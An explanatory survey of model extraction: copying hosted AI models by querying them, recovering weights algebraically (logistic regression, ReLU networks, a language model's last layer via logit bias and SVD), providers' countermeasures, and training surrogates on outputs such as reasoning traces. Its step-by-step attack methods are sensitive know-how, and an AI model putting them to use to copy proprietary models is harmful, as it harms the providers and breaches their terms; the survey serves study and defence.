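# Copying AI Models and Proprietary Data through Queries and Synthetic Data

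## What can be copied, and what each answer gives away

Model extraction is the copying of all or part of an artificial intelligence model by sending it questions and recording its answers. It concerns companies that sell the use of a model but keep the model itself on their own machines. Their customers can use each answer as an example for training another model. Researchers studied this possibility well before today's chatbots existed, and it has since become a public dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude. Questions can also reveal some of the data used to train a model, and models can generate artificial data to substitute for a private dataset.

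### How a hosted model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works in tokens, short units of text that are typically a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named the softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose "The capital of Australia is" had only three possible continuations, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks one token, usually at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

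A model turns text into logits using its weights, the numbers that make up the model. A developer sets them by training on examples. For each example, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k y_k \log p_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases: pre-training on enormous bodies of text, much of it from the public internet, and post-training, in which the model imitates selected solutions and is rewarded for solving hard problems. The training calculation is the same whether a paid expert or another model wrote the examples.

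A hosted model runs on machines that its provider controls. Customers reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers without exposing the weights. The target model is the proprietary model that someone tries to copy (papers also call it the "victim" or "teacher"), and the surrogate model, or "student", is the copy trained on the target's answers. Copying a model through queries is different from an intruder or insider stealing its files. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign whose operators broke no encryption and compromised no database.

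### Four things of value

The weights give the most complete copy of a model, since whoever holds them can run it without the provider and alter it at will. They are also expensive to produce. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a hardware cost of 61,000 dollars for training a 340-million-weight model once, and CNAS puts the cost of large training runs in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. A model's answers alone can reveal its weights only under restrictive conditions.

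Behaviour, the way a model maps inputs to outputs, is a looser target because a copy can reproduce it without resembling the original inside. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-weight surrogates on the answers of a 70-billion-weight target. Most commercial disputes concern behaviour, because a competitor who wants a model that writes good code does not need the target's weights if a different set works.

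Training data is the third asset. A developer may have licensed it, paid people to write it or gathered it from its own customers. The finished model can memorise some of it, which means storing passages in a form that it can reproduce. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is especially likely to be memorised.

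Attackers can also copy what surrounds a deployed model. An insurer that builds a claims assistant may rent the model and own none of its weights. The insurer supplies the standing instructions that accompany each request, the tools that the assistant can use (such as a payment system) and the retrieval database, a collection of documents that the assistant searches for answers. Zhao and colleagues class standing instructions as "significant commercial assets" and treat their theft as a separate type of attack. Copying any of this material harms the insurer, whereas copying the model's behaviour harms the model's provider.

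### What an answer contains

How much a copier learns from one query depends on what the API returns. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of output for classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The same levels apply to a language model's choice of the next token, as in the Australian example:

| What the API returns | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
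| Label only | Canberra |
| Label and score | Canberra 0.67 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | Canberra 0.67, Sydney 0.24 |
| All scores | Canberra 0.67, Sydney 0.24, Melbourne 0.09 |
| Logits | Canberra 2, Sydney 1, Melbourne 0 |

Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities, because adding the same number to all three logits leaves the softmax unchanged. The difference between a bare label and scores is larger. A copier who has the scores can use them in place of the ones and zeros in the cross-entropy, so the surrogate learns how the target ranks the wrong answers as well as its top answer.

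Limiting the scores a model returns does not necessarily make it much harder to copy. Jagielski and colleagues targeted an image classifier that its developers had trained on 1 billion proprietary photographs, and used it to label about 130,000 public images in 1,000 classes. A surrogate trained on the images' original labels included the right class in its top five guesses 83.5 per cent of the time. Training on the target's full scores raised this to 84.8 per cent, and training on only the five highest of the 1,000 scores for each image gave 85.0 per cent.

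Many commercial language models return only text, but this still supplies a good deal of training material. Each token in an answer is an example of what the target wrote after the preceding tokens, so a 500-token answer yields 500 examples. The text often omits the reasoning trace, which the model writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, its users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. The company trained student models from the same starting model, either on this visible material or with the exact traces, to measure how much more cybersecurity skill the traces would transfer. After the first round of training, students with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. After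 additional training, the student with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better at smaller amounts, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. These are a provider's internal measurements in a single domain. They suggest that hidden traces are valuable to a copier, but that the visible material contains much of what a student can use.

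### How close a copy can come

Jagielski and colleagues rank the meanings of "copy" from strictest to loosest. The strictest, exact extraction, means reproducing the target's architecture and every one of its weights. For many networks no set of queries can achieve this, because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, a very common kind of neuron outputs the larger of zero and its weighted input. Doubling its incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the input) while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's answers, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell the two versions apart.

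The strictest goal that remains is functional equivalence: the surrogate gives the same output as the target on every possible input, including inputs that no customer would ever send. Two weaker goals matter more in practice. Write $T(x)$ for the target's answer to an input $x$, $S(x)$ for the surrogate's answer and $y$ for the correct one. Then

$$\text{capability} = \Pr_{(x,y)}[\,S(x) = y\,], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x}[\,S(x) = T(x)\,]$$

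with the inputs drawn from whatever range of questions the copier cares about. Capability, which Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy, is how often the surrogate is right. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, mistakes included.

A surrogate can match the target's capability without having high fidelity. Suppose the target answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. A surrogate also answers 80 correctly, but its 20 mistakes are on questions that the target got right. The models agree only on the 60 questions that both answered correctly, so the surrogate's fidelity is 60 per cent. A surrogate that answered all 100 correctly would be more capable than the target, but its fidelity would be only 80 per cent.

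Liu and colleagues found a gap of this kind between two methods that each used 1,000 queries. SeqKD trains the surrogate on the target's complete responses, while Model Leeching keeps only the answer text parsed from them. The surrogates averaged 61.10 and 61.05 per cent on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. But on a measure of how closely their free-form responses resembled the target's, SeqKD scored 0.337 and Model Leeching 0.073. The accuracy figures do not show how much either surrogate learned from the target, because both began as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which could already answer many such questions.

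A competitor who wants a product will usually care about capability. Fidelity matters to someone planning a further attack, such as finding inputs that cause errors in the surrogate and trying them on the target. Fidelity is also harder to obtain by training. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks to classify small pictures of clothing, using the same data but different random starting points and data orderings. The networks agreed on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test pictures and on 60.2 per cent of pictures made of random noise. Part of a network's behaviour depends on chance events in its training, which a copier cannot reproduce from the target's answers.

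### Copying by query, in four stages

Liu and colleagues divide the process into choosing queries, collecting answers, training the surrogate and evaluating it. The choice of queries largely determines which part of the target's behaviour the copy acquires. Most of the methods in their comparison use existing questions, drawn from a shared pool of twelve public collections that include chat logs, mathematics problems and science quizzes. Other methods generate new questions, for example by starting from a few seeds in one subject and asking follow-ups. Either way, the copier has a query budget, which is the number of requests it can afford or the provider will allow.

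The copier collects the queries $q_1, \dots, q_B$ and the responses $r_1, \dots, r_B$ into a training set $\mathcal{D} = \{(q_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}$, where $B$ is the query budget. Copiers can also ask for responses other than solutions for the surrogate to imitate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes copiers who ask the target to criticise a chain of reasoning or to grade another model's work and explain the grade. CNAS adds data cleaning, in which the target finds errors and duplicates in a training set the copier already has. A provider that looks only for requests for worked solutions would miss these uses.

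In the third stage, the copier trains the surrogate on $\mathcal{D}$, commonly starting from a model with public weights that can already use language. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the next-token training described above to the target's responses. More complex methods train the surrogate to prefer the target's responses to its own, or train a second network to tell the two apart and reward the surrogate when that network mistakes its responses for the target's.

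Copiers test the surrogate on questions that were not in its training set. A researcher can compare the surrogate with the target on capability and fidelity. A commercial copier may only want to know whether the product has improved, and can send more queries on whatever the surrogate still does badly.

### Distillation, with and without permission

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is common in the AI industry. A large model is slow and expensive to run. A small model trained on its answers can keep much of its skill at a fraction of the cost, or fit on a phone. Anthropic describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. According to CNAS, Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions with public weights, OpenAI sells tools that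 let business customers distil its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. An owner distilling its own model has better material than an outsider because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, it can train the student on the teacher's internal activations, which outsiders never see.

The dispute is about permission. Major providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing systems on model outputs, and distillation against the owner's wishes is called unauthorised distillation. It can look technically the same as permitted distillation. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, calls distillation "not obviously illegal" and describes a competitor who pays for access, keeps within the rate limits and still extracts what makes a rival's model valuable. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method in its catalogue also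 has benign uses, which makes detection difficult.

Companies and agencies mostly write of "adversarial" distillation, but they define it differently. OpenAI applies the term to any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. CNAS uses it only for extraction from American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary or firms under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that copied an American rival would fall under OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique"; its accusations concern the scale of the activity, its targets and the breach of terms of use. Apart from their commercial concerns, developers also raise a safety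 concern that a surrogate may acquire a target's skill in, for example, finding software vulnerabilities without the safeguards that restrict how customers can use it.

### Two uses of synthetic data

Synthetic data is text, images, code or records produced by a model or program rather than collected from the world. Developers want it because, as CNAS observes, the supply of internet text is finite and the owners of proprietary datasets restrict access to them. Many therefore prompt their own models to write new tasks and solutions for the next generation of models. When a copier prompts someone else's model instead, the resulting questions and answers are also synthetic data, and they are the set $\mathcal{D}$ on which the surrogate trains.

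Synthetic data can also replace a dataset that belongs to someone else. A bank's records of fraudulent payments might be worth a great deal to a rival with no fraud history. The rival could try to generate artificial payments with the same statistical patterns, using either general knowledge of how fraud works or a generator trained on the real records. The value here lies in the bank's data, and the rival may never have queried a model that the bank owns. How well the substitute works depends on how many of the useful patterns it preserves, and a generator trained on real payments may reproduce some of those payments exactly.

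## Recovering a model's weights from its answers

For some models, a customer can calculate the weights by treating the answers as equations. The simplest case is logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)}}$$

A model with $d$ inputs has $d$ weights and one bias, so a copier has $d+1$ unknowns to find. Rearranging the formula gives

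$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

and each exact probability therefore supplies one linear equation. Any $d+1$ queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a lender sells access to a model that scores loan applications on two inputs. A copier sends three queries:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
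| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8808 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first row gives $b = 0.5$. The second gives $w_1 + b = 2$, so $w_1 = 1.5$, and the third gives $w_2 = -2$. The copier can now work out the lender's answer to any application without paying for it. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places would not help the lender much, since the same calculation would then give $b = 0.49$, $w_1 = 1.50$ and $w_2 = -2.01$.

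In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) solved such systems for logistic regressions trained on several datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices, and the copies matched the targets on every input the team tested. The amount of training data did not affect the number of queries, because it does not change the number of unknowns in the model. The team also attacked two live services, using targets trained in their own accounts. Copying a logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying decision trees on BigML took between 1,150 and 4,013 queries. A decision tree has no such equation to solve, so they used the returned confidence scores to identify which branch each input had followed.

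Withholding the scores slows copying down. The answer "approve" alone shows only which side of the model's dividing line an application falls on, so the copier has to search for the line. Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks still matched their targets on over 99 per cent of possible inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used the scores.

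### Networks with kinks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons, and its equations are no longer linear. Many networks use ReLUs, the neurons introduced earlier whose output never falls below zero. A ReLU network's output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, when the slope changes abruptly.

For example, a neuron might compute $\max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 4)$ and feed the output with a weight of 3. Its weighted input is zero at the point (1, 2). The neuron contributes nothing on one side of that point, while on the other it raises the output by 6 for each unit of $x_1$ and by 3 for each unit of $x_2$. All the other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so subtracting one side's slope from the other's leaves only this neuron's 6 and 3, which shows that its weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. If the weights are taken to be 2 and 1, the bias must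 be −4 to make the input zero at (1, 2). The copier can't separate the outgoing 3 from the incoming weights, but doesn't need to, because scaling one up and the other down to match doesn't change the model's answers.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) turned this observation into an attack on deeper networks. The program searches along random lines through the input space for points where the slope changes, and measures the change in each direction. Once it has recovered the first layer, it removes that layer's effect and starts on the next. These measurements don't reveal each neuron's sign, which determines the side of the slope change on which the neuron is active. The paper's general method for finding the signs needs only a modest number of queries, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

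| Network (inputs, hidden neurons, output) | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | about 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The copies are almost perfect, but the conditions favored the attacker, who knew the target's architecture, could send any numbers as inputs and received full outputs computed with 64-bit arithmetic. Much of the later research relaxes one of these conditions or reduces the computation required.

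*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method whose computation grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. The paper applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) addressed targets that return only a class label, without the scores an attacker would use to measure slopes. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can look for those bends instead.

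In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that the label-only attack always runs in polynomial time. Some neurons are active for almost every input, and a single one of these can block the attack. Ignoring it introduces a real error. To recover it, the attacker has to find an input that switches it off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

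Research in 2026 has eased some of the practical limits. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude for label-only attacks, in tests on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small image classifier from the 1990s. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address targets whose architecture is unknown to the attacker. Deep networks remain difficult to extract. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their attack access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, which no customer would have. On their largest artificial network, the attack still recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer, though it recovered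 51 to 57 when they used Leaky ReLU, a variant that passes a weak signal even on its inactive side.

### The last layer of a language model

Commercial language models are far too large and complicated for these attacks, but their final step is a plain matrix multiplication. The network turns the text so far into a list of $n$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$, and $n$ is the model's hidden width. A matrix $W$, with one row for each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary, converts this vector into logits:

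$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its 32,000 logits are all combinations of the same 4,096 numbers.

For example, suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Three prompts might then produce the logits (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so someone who sees only the logits can work out that the model computes them from two numbers. In general, the logit vectors from $N$ prompts form a matrix $Q = WH$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors. The rank of $Q$ is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. It cannot exceed the width $n$, and it normally equals $n$ once the copier has sent more than $n$ varied prompts.

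Rounding errors in real answers make the exact rank hard to determine, so researchers use a singular value decomposition, which writes $Q$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. $\Sigma$ lists how strongly the answers vary in each independent direction. The first $n$ values are large and the rest are close to zero, so counting the large ones gives the width. The product $U\Sigma$ also gives the last layer $W$ multiplied by an unknown $n \times n$ matrix $G$. The logits alone cannot fully determine $G$, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}h$ would give the same answers, since $(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$.

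Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six models with public weights. They found the width to within one dimension for every model except GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions at its normal numerical precision. After solving for the best $G$, they recovered the weights with a typical error of 0.0006 or less, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

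The commercial APIs of the time did not return all the logits. OpenAI's gave log probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. A large bias brought a chosen token into the returned five, and subtracting the known bias recovered its logit relative to the others. The team could rebuild a full vector in this way, four tokens per query. With OpenAI's permission, they applied the method to five of its models:

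| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | undisclosed | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | undisclosed | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the team not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Despite the low prices, finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million queries, and the team estimated that recovering the full layer would take up to 400 million.

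Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under 1,000 dollars. The singular values fell sharply between positions 4,600 and 4,650. From this they guessed a width of 4,096, although the measurement was some 12 per cent higher, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted answers in the sample would have raised the count.

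### What the providers changed

Both results date from early 2024 and depended on features that providers have since restricted. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing. Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the team's web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A customer noticed the effect and reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned log probabilities.

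This change made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that the bias alone can be enough, at roughly ten times the cost of using it together with log probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that would work if the bias feature were removed completely, but customers use that feature to block unwanted words and control the form of an answer.

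A provider can also alter the logits. Carlini and colleagues padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small with extra dimensions carrying weak random signals, so that a model 768 wide appeared to be 1,024 wide. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes perturbing the logits with a method borrowed from text watermarking, also to disrupt the width estimate. Simple random noise seems to protect the weights better than the width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing noise to the logits of a toy model 64 wide. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, but the estimated width was still 64 at every noise level tested.

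According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose scores for the 20 most likely tokens. That is too few for the rank calculation, which needs thousands of scores per prompt, but enough to reveal the number format of a model's logits. Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified this format from one API call in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. The format is an engineering choice and reveals none of the weights. The softmax shifts all the logits by the same constant, so the team searched for the shift that turns the 20 returned values back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

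### Why the rest of the model stays hidden

The last layer holds a small share of a language model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, it has about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2 per cent of the total. To recover the rest, a copier could work forwards from the input, as in the ReLU attacks, or backwards from the recovered last layer.

Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why working forwards fails. The ReLU attacks measure slopes by changing an input very slightly, but a language model accepts only whole tokens, and a customer can't send a word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Language models also use smoother neurons than ReLUs, along with components such as attention, which combines information from different positions in the text. Their APIs return numbers of limited precision, and small errors multiply from layer to layer. In the 2020 attack, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first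 layer grew to $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could ruin the third until the team devised a way to refine the estimates. Size is another obstacle, since even a 7-billion-weight model is nearly 6,000 times as large as the 1.2-million-parameter network of 2023. Cryptographers are working on some of these problems, though an advance on one would still leave the others. The CRYPTO conference in August 2026 included a paper on extracting networks with non-linear activations.

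A copier working backwards from the last layer next meets a non-linear layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past it. Khilar argues that the answers may not contain enough information to recover the remaining weights. In one of his toy models, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix below the last layer could change without altering any output, because no input ever exercised them. He could also add two neurons that cancelled each other out, and no query would reveal them. These are small constructed examples, and he leaves open whether the result can be proved for realistic architectures. Even if the exact weights can't be recovered, a copier may not need them.

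Some theoretical work therefore studies models' behaviour directly. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds low-rank patterns in the logits over whole sequences of tokens, beyond the limit that the last layer imposes on the logits for a single token. These patterns might eventually help someone approximate a model through queries, but they do not identify its weights.

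### What one layer is worth to a rival

A model's width is a clue to its size. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, and suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo might use a similar number for each token. They added that its total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. A rival could use such an estimate and the provider's prices to guess the provider's costs. Repeated measurements could also reveal when the provider had replaced or retrained the model.

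The layer could help with other attacks. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same low-rank property to reconstruct hidden prompts from log probabilities. But the layer is of little use to a company that wants a better product, because it converts one network's hidden vectors into token scores, and a rival's network produces different vectors. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" to knowing the layer, and Finlayson and colleagues thought that the width alone would not improve a competitor's model. A rival can gain much more by training on the target's answers.

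## Training a copy on a model's answers

When a target returns only text, a copier trains the surrogate by raising the probability that it gives to each token of the target's answer. Take a query $q$ and a response made up of the tokens $r_1, \dots, r_L$. The training program adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_S(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $p_S$ is the surrogate's probability. Each term is the cross-entropy introduced earlier, with the target's token as the correct one. The sum covers only the response, so the surrogate learns to answer queries and not to write them.

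A copier who could see the target's full probabilities, $p_T$, would use them in place of the single token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_T(k \mid q, r_{<t}) \log p_S(k \mid q, r_{<t})$$

In the Australian example, the target gave Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target writes "Canberra". The text loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, and it keeps falling until the surrogate gives Canberra a probability of 1. The full loss is 0.90, and it reaches its minimum of 0.83 when the surrogate's probabilities equal the target's.

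Text can convey nearly the same information, but it takes many answers. If the copier asked the question thousands of times and the target sampled its answers at random, about 67 per cent would be Canberra and 24 per cent Sydney. In practice, a copier asks most questions only once. Liu and colleagues also had their target always choose its most likely token, so Sydney would never have appeared in the training data.

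### Where the queries come from

Existing prompts are the easiest source. Of the 100,000 prompts in Liu and colleagues' shared pool, 80 per cent came from one public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gathered a broad set of ChatGPT's answers without querying the model, because people had already posted them online. They took about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users shared their chats, some 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 from public chat servers. A provider that monitors only its own API would not notice anyone collecting such material.

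If no suitable collection of questions exists, a model can write them. To copy ChatGPT's knowledge of facts found in Wikipedia, Gudibande and colleagues began with ten pairs of short questions and answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five pairs and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000 pairs. ChatGPT supplied the answers along with the questions, so its output could go straight into the training set.

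The follow-up method in Liu and colleagues' comparison is QEDKS, which is designed to extract knowledge of a particular field. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it started from three questions, produced 498 more from templates and used the other 499 for follow-ups. A copier can use this approach to explore a subject without knowing enough about it to write a full list of questions.

### From copied style to copied skill

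In early 2023 several groups trained small public models on the outputs of OpenAI's systems, and the results seemed close to the originals. Stanford's Alpaca was among the best known. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. According to Gudibande and colleagues, many people in the industry came to believe that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

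Gudibande and colleagues tested this belief by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They started from public models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights and used up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models trained on the broad collection of chats did no better than before, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

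| Starting model | Before imitation | After broad chat data | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The broad data had mostly taught the surrogates ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81 per cent of the time, almost matching the 83 per cent for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, the surrogate explained a machine-learning method with the same kind of opening paragraph, list and summary as ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors.

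The team's explanation was that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much data as they had collected from ChatGPT. A larger starting model improved the scores far more than extra imitation data did. They concluded that this kind of copying poses little risk to a company with a large lead in pre-training. A company that adds private training data to a publicly available model is at greater risk, since a rival can start with the same public model. However, they had tried only simple ways of gathering answers and acknowledged that better ones might change the result.

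Two projects in January 2025 then transferred considerable skill in mathematics and science by training on reasoning traces instead of ordinary chat. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller public models on about 800,000 examples, including some 600,000 reasoning examples filtered for correct answers. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so this was distillation with permission. But the students learned from text alone, so an outsider with the same text could have trained them the same way.

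In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an outside customer's access to send 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned its reasoning traces at the time. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two of Alibaba's public Qwen models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000, spread over 50 subjects and weighted towards long traces. Training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

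| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| The same model after s1 training | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| 32B model distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. AIME is an American math competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the s1 model's improvement there amounts to solving 15 instead of 8. Muennighoff and colleagues raised this to 17, one fewer than Gemini solved, by making the model continue when it would have stopped reasoning.

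The choice of examples seems to have mattered. A model trained on 1,000 random examples solved 11 of the AIME problems, compared with 15 for the model trained on the chosen examples. A model trained on all 59,000 solved 16, which is well within the margin of error of 15, at more than 50 times the training cost. The chosen solutions did not all need to be correct. The team's grader judged only 53.6 per cent of them correct, and the team kept the others because they wanted the surrogate to learn the process of reasoning. A later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

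Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their starting model had already picked up the ability to reason in pre-training, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. This agrees with the 2023 finding that the starting model sets much of the limit. If they are right, small models should gain less from so few examples, and the figures in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) bear this out:

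| Size of Qwen student | AIME after s1's 1,000 examples | AIME after R1 distillation | MATH after s1's 1,000 examples | MATH after R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.7 | 40.0 | 42.6 | 81.8 |
| 7B | 10.0 | 36.7 | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| 14B | 23.3 | 58.6 | 79.4 | 90.4 |
| 32B | 36.7 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 91.4 |

The difference in teachers may explain part of the gap, since Gemini wrote one set of traces and R1 the other. The scores for the 32-billion-weight models also differ from those in the previous table, presumably because the teams tested them under different conditions. Even so, the 1.5-billion-weight model gained little from 1,000 examples and seems to have learned a great deal from the larger set.

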